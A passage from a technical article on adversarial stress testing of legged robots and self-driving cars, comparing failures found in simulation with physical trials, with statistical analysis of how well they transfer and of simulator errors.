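Without further constraints, the attacker tended to jump between the extremes of its range, which real sensor errors don't do. Shi and colleagues therefore added a penalty on large network weights, which limits how sharply the output can change with the input. Unlike adaptive stress testing, the method has no term for likelihood, so only the ranges, the rate limit and this penalty keep the attacks plausible.

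Within those limits, no single kind of disturbance (commands, orientation errors or foot forces) made the robot fall, but every combination of two kinds did.

### The same attack on the real robot

On the physical ANYmal, Shi and colleagues attacked only the commands and the orientation estimate, because they could not accurately reproduce the simulated forces. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in the laboratory. With the errors scaled down to at most 2°, it stayed upright in both. The agreement at 2° is evidence that the simulator does not make every attack look dangerous.

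The paper doesn't report how many times either test was run. The attack was also stopped before the robot hit the ground, to protect the hardware.

Errors of this size do occur. When Shi and colleagues compared the robot's orientation estimate with motion-capture measurements on a flat indoor floor, the peak error was almost 3°, and such errors tend to grow on uneven or slippery ground. But the attacker, unlike natural sources of error, chooses each error to suit the robot's current state and pairs it with a matching command. Although every value in the attack is plausible, the probability of the whole sequence is unknown. Shi and colleagues call the risk of meeting such a failure in operation non-negligible but do not estimate it.

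### A hundred volunteers with joysticks

In an often-cited test from the same study, 100 volunteers, all with a background in robotics, looked for a robot's weaknesses by hand. The test took place in simulation and used an easier target, a small policy that walks without terrain sensing and was trained without random pushes. Each volunteer had five minutes to topple the robot, using joysticks to push its body with up to 100 N along each axis and to override its sideways and turning commands.

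Three of the 100 volunteers succeeded. In their attacks the robot stayed up for 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for a trained attacker. The trained attacker also caused more violent falls. To make the comparison fairer, Shi and colleagues withheld the joint readings from this attacker and let it act only five times a second. It still had its whole training period to learn in, while each volunteer had five minutes, so the result reflects the value of practice in a simulator more than human ingenuity.

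Scripted pushes were no better than the volunteers at causing falls. Shi and colleagues tried four standard tests on the same policy, including a constant push and a maximum-strength push in a random direction every two seconds. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while a trained attacker with the same force limits caused a fall every time.

### Whether repairs hold up

Shi and colleagues then retrained the competition policy, with the attacker replacing the usual random disturbances 5% of the time. A newly trained attacker could not topple the retrained policy in simulation. On the real robot, the retrained policy also withstood orientation errors of up to 5° while an operator pushed it. On a wet whiteboard and on a mattress, the original policy quickly lost its balance and the retrained one recovered. The retrained policy's average speed error changed by less than 0.01 m/s on each of four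 simulated terrains, so it had not become safer by walking more cautiously.

These results again lack trial counts. The failure of the second attack is also weak evidence that no vulnerabilities remain, because each training run produces an attacker with a single strategy. In a simulation with the simpler policy, after retraining against pushes to the left, a second attacker found that the robot was still vulnerable to pushes to the right.

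Dawson and colleagues tested *RADIUM*, the sampling method that predicts failures and repairs the policy, on a one-tenth-scale car that has to use a depth camera to overtake other vehicles. They ran 20 physical trials of each policy under conditions drawn from the operating distribution.

| Policy | Failures in 1,000 simulations | Failures in 20 physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 5 (25%) |
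| Repaired | 0.6% | 1 (5%) |

They describe the repaired policy as five times safer. That may be right, but a difference at least this large would appear in about 18% of such experiments even if the repair had changed nothing.

The 20 conditions in the table were drawn at random, so the table doesn't show whether the predicted failures recur. Dawson and colleagues show a single hardware example of each policy in its own predicted worst case. The original policy crashed, and the repaired policy did not.

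The earlier study by Dawson and Fan also shows examples but does not report failure rates. A robot arm knocked over a bottle because its original policy did not account for the bottle's uncertain centre of mass, and the repaired policy pushed the bottle without toppling it. In another demonstration, small wheeled robots searched for others that were hiding. The hiders easily evaded searchers following the original paths, but not those following the repaired ones.

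Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid together with an attacker that disturbs both its observations and its motor commands. The attacker is penalized for each step on which it acts, so it learns to attack only when the robot is vulnerable. They argue that constant attacks would teach the policy to always move too cautiously. They report that the physical robot crossed difficult terrain and followed fast whole-body movements. The deployed robot runs without the attacker, so its success on rough ground supports the training method but doesn't show that the falls found in simulation would have happened on hardware.

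### Transfer rates from a test track

The clearest measured rates come from driving. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested a full-size car running Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian is crossing. The pedestrian stops partway, then walks on. Three numbers define a configuration: when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they hesitate.

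The researchers built a detailed copy of the test track in a simulator and ran 1,294 random configurations. About 2% were unsafe, meaning the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. They then took seven configurations to the track and repeated each one with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Two had failed in simulation (F), three had passed but lay close to failures (M), and two had passed with only safe configurations around them (S).

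| Configuration | Closest distance in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Closest distances on track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2 | 2.06–6.19 m |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 3 | 1.58–3.24 m |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 0 | 7.20–7.89 m |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 0 | 3.40–14.38 m |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1 | 1.94–6.36 m |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 0 | 2.79–8.50 m |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 0 | 6.36–9.00 m |

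Five of the eight runs of simulated failures were unsafe on the track (62.5%), and one of them ended in a collision with the dummy. Of the 15 runs of simulated passes, one was unsafe (6.7%). The 95% confidence intervals are wide (24–91% and 0.2–32%), even assuming the runs are independent.

The runs are not fully independent, because several share a configuration. Both configurations that failed in simulation produced at least one unsafe run on the robot, as did one of the five that passed. If the simulation results were unrelated to safety on the robot and three of the seven configurations were dangerous, both simulated failures would be among those three one time in seven. Seven configurations are too few to establish whether failure in simulation predicts unsafe runs on the robot.

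M3's simulated distance was larger than that of S1, which Fremont and colleagues had classed as clearly safe, so the safety margin alone did not indicate a risk. They had marked M3 as marginal because configurations near it failed. A tester who can do only a few physical runs would therefore do well to look at a configuration's neighbours as well as its own margin.

An unsafe run on the track may also have a different cause from the unsafe run in simulation. Fremont and colleagues replayed the car's logs and attributed the F1 collision to perception, because Apollo had stopped detecting the pedestrian for at least a second. Repairing only the planning would not have prevented this collision. In another unsafe run of F1, Apollo detected the pedestrian, but its planner kept switching between yielding and overtaking.

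A car on a flat road is a simpler physical system than a robot that makes and breaks contact with the ground, so these percentages may not carry over to walking robots.

### Failures that the simulator never showed

In the track scenario, 98% of random configurations pass in simulation and 2% fail. If 62.5% of the simulated failures are real, they make up about 1.25% of all configurations. If more than about 1.3% of the simulated passes were unsafe on the track, most of the real failures would come from configurations that had passed in simulation.

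The track runs can't exclude this. The measured failure rate of 6.7% is probably too high for a typical pass, because ten of the 15 runs used marginal configurations. All five runs of S1 and S2 were safe, but that is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

The small car gives stronger evidence in the same direction. Its original policy failed in 5 of 20 physical trials (25%), compared with 4.4% of simulations. If the true physical rate were 4.4%, five or more failures in 20 trials would happen about 0.15% of the time. Even if every condition that failed in simulation also failed on hardware, those conditions would account for only 4.4 of the 25 percentage points. The other four-fifths of the physical failures would come from conditions that passed in simulation. That share would still be about half if the physical rate were 8.7%, the lower end of its confidence interval.

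However few simulator calls a search needs, it can only find failures that the simulator can reproduce. Dawson and colleagues give loose cables and lost data packets as examples of failures that their simulator could not predict.

### How simulator errors move the boundary

The toy humanoid from the section on gradients shows how errors can occur in both directions. Its policy subtracts a tenth of the current lean at each step and fails in that simulator from any initial lean above 15.0°. Suppose the real robot differs from the simulator in one respect.

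| Real robot | Fails above | Wrong verdicts from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Motors 50% stronger than simulated | 17.3° | False failures from 15.0° to 17.3° |
| Corrections arrive one step late | 13.4° | Hidden failures from 13.4° to 15.0° |
| Corrections cannot exceed 1° per step | 13.7° | Hidden failures from 13.7° to 15.0° |

Delays and motor limits make the real robot weaker than a simulated one without them, so leaving them out of the simulator mostly hides failures. Errors in modeling contact can either hide real failures or create false ones. If the simulated feet have too little grip, the search finds slips that the real robot's rubber feet would never produce, and if they have too much, it misses real slips.

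Fremont and colleagues suspected errors in the test-track car's starting position, dynamics and sensor data, and in the speed of the computer running Apollo. They also had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To separate the causes, they measured the dummy's timing in four track runs and simulated each run five more times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not fully capture a slight uphill slope. The five repeats also differed from one another, but less than they differed from the real run.

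A search returns false failures more often than random testing does. Suppose every configuration of a humanoid has a real margin of +0.10 m, and the simulator adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05 m to each. A random configuration then fails in simulation about 2% of the time. Among 1,000 configurations, the lowest simulated margin will be about −0.06 m. A search for the lowest margin will return that configuration because the simulator underestimates its margin most, even though the real robot is no weaker there than anywhere else.

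A failure found in simulation is more likely to occur on the robot if its margin is far below zero. The condition that Akella and colleagues used for verification can also be applied to failures. If the gap between simulated and real trajectories can change the margin by at most $L\varepsilon$, a counterexample with a simulated margin below $-L\varepsilon$ also fails on the robot. For their Segway, a counterexample with a simulated margin below −0.125 radians would also fail on the robot in at least 95% of runs.

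This rule would not have helped on the test track. In one run of F1, the closest distance was 4 m larger than in simulation. The margin in that scenario can't fall below −2.5 m, because a distance can't be negative, so no simulated failure there could be severe enough to guarantee a failure on the track.

### A second simulator as a filter

An easier check is to rerun each counterexample in another simulator with a different contact model, different motor delays or a different integration method. This takes one extra episode per counterexample. Suppose 60% of the failures from one simulator are real, and another simulator reproduces 90% of the real ones and 30% of the false ones. Keeping only the failures that occur in both simulators raises the real share to 82% but discards a tenth of the real failures.

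A second simulator helps most when its errors differ from those of the first. If both leave out the same motor delay or use similar friction models, the second might reproduce 80% of the false failures, and the share of remaining failures that are real would rise only to 63%. Varying the delay, friction and motor strength within one simulator is a partial substitute, since a failure that still occurs after all of these changes depends less on any one setting.

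To find hidden failures, the tester has to run the second simulator on a sample of configurations that passed in the first, because filtering counterexamples does not reveal them. A physical test is most informative on configurations where the two simulators disagree.

Shahrooei et al. similarly reran counterexamples from a fast simulator in a more accurate one, and many of the failures did not recur. Shi et al., Fremont et al. and Dawson et al. each tested counterexamples from one simulator on hardware, so their results don't show how much filtering them in a second simulator would have improved the transfer rate.

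### Which failures reach the hardware

Researchers stage only the failures they can stage safely, and these may not be typical. Shi and colleagues ran their physical attacks on flat ground to avoid damage. In simulation, an attacker that could sense the terrain steered the robot to the edge of a staircase and then toppled it there. It is unknown whether this would work on the real robot, and a fall on stairs involves more contacts that could be simulated inaccurately.

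Equipment and space also limit which tests can be run. In the driving study, a separate group of simulated failures occurred when the pedestrian started late. The track hardware made these hard to reproduce, so both failures tested on the track came from the main group. Dawson and Fan cut their hide-and-seek task to three seekers and five hiders because the arena had no room for more.

Larger samples are practical for some machines. Estimating a transfer rate near 60% to within ten percentage points takes about 90 independent runs of simulated failures. Each track run took 10 to 15 minutes, so 90 runs would take 15 to 23 hours, plus the half-day that about eight people needed to set up the scenario. Showing that fewer than 1% of cases that pass in simulation fail on hardware takes about 300 runs without a failure, or 50 to 75 hours. For a humanoid that may break when it falls, the 90 runs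 of simulated failures would probably be harder than the 300 runs of simulated passes, unless a harness can catch the robot without changing how it moves.
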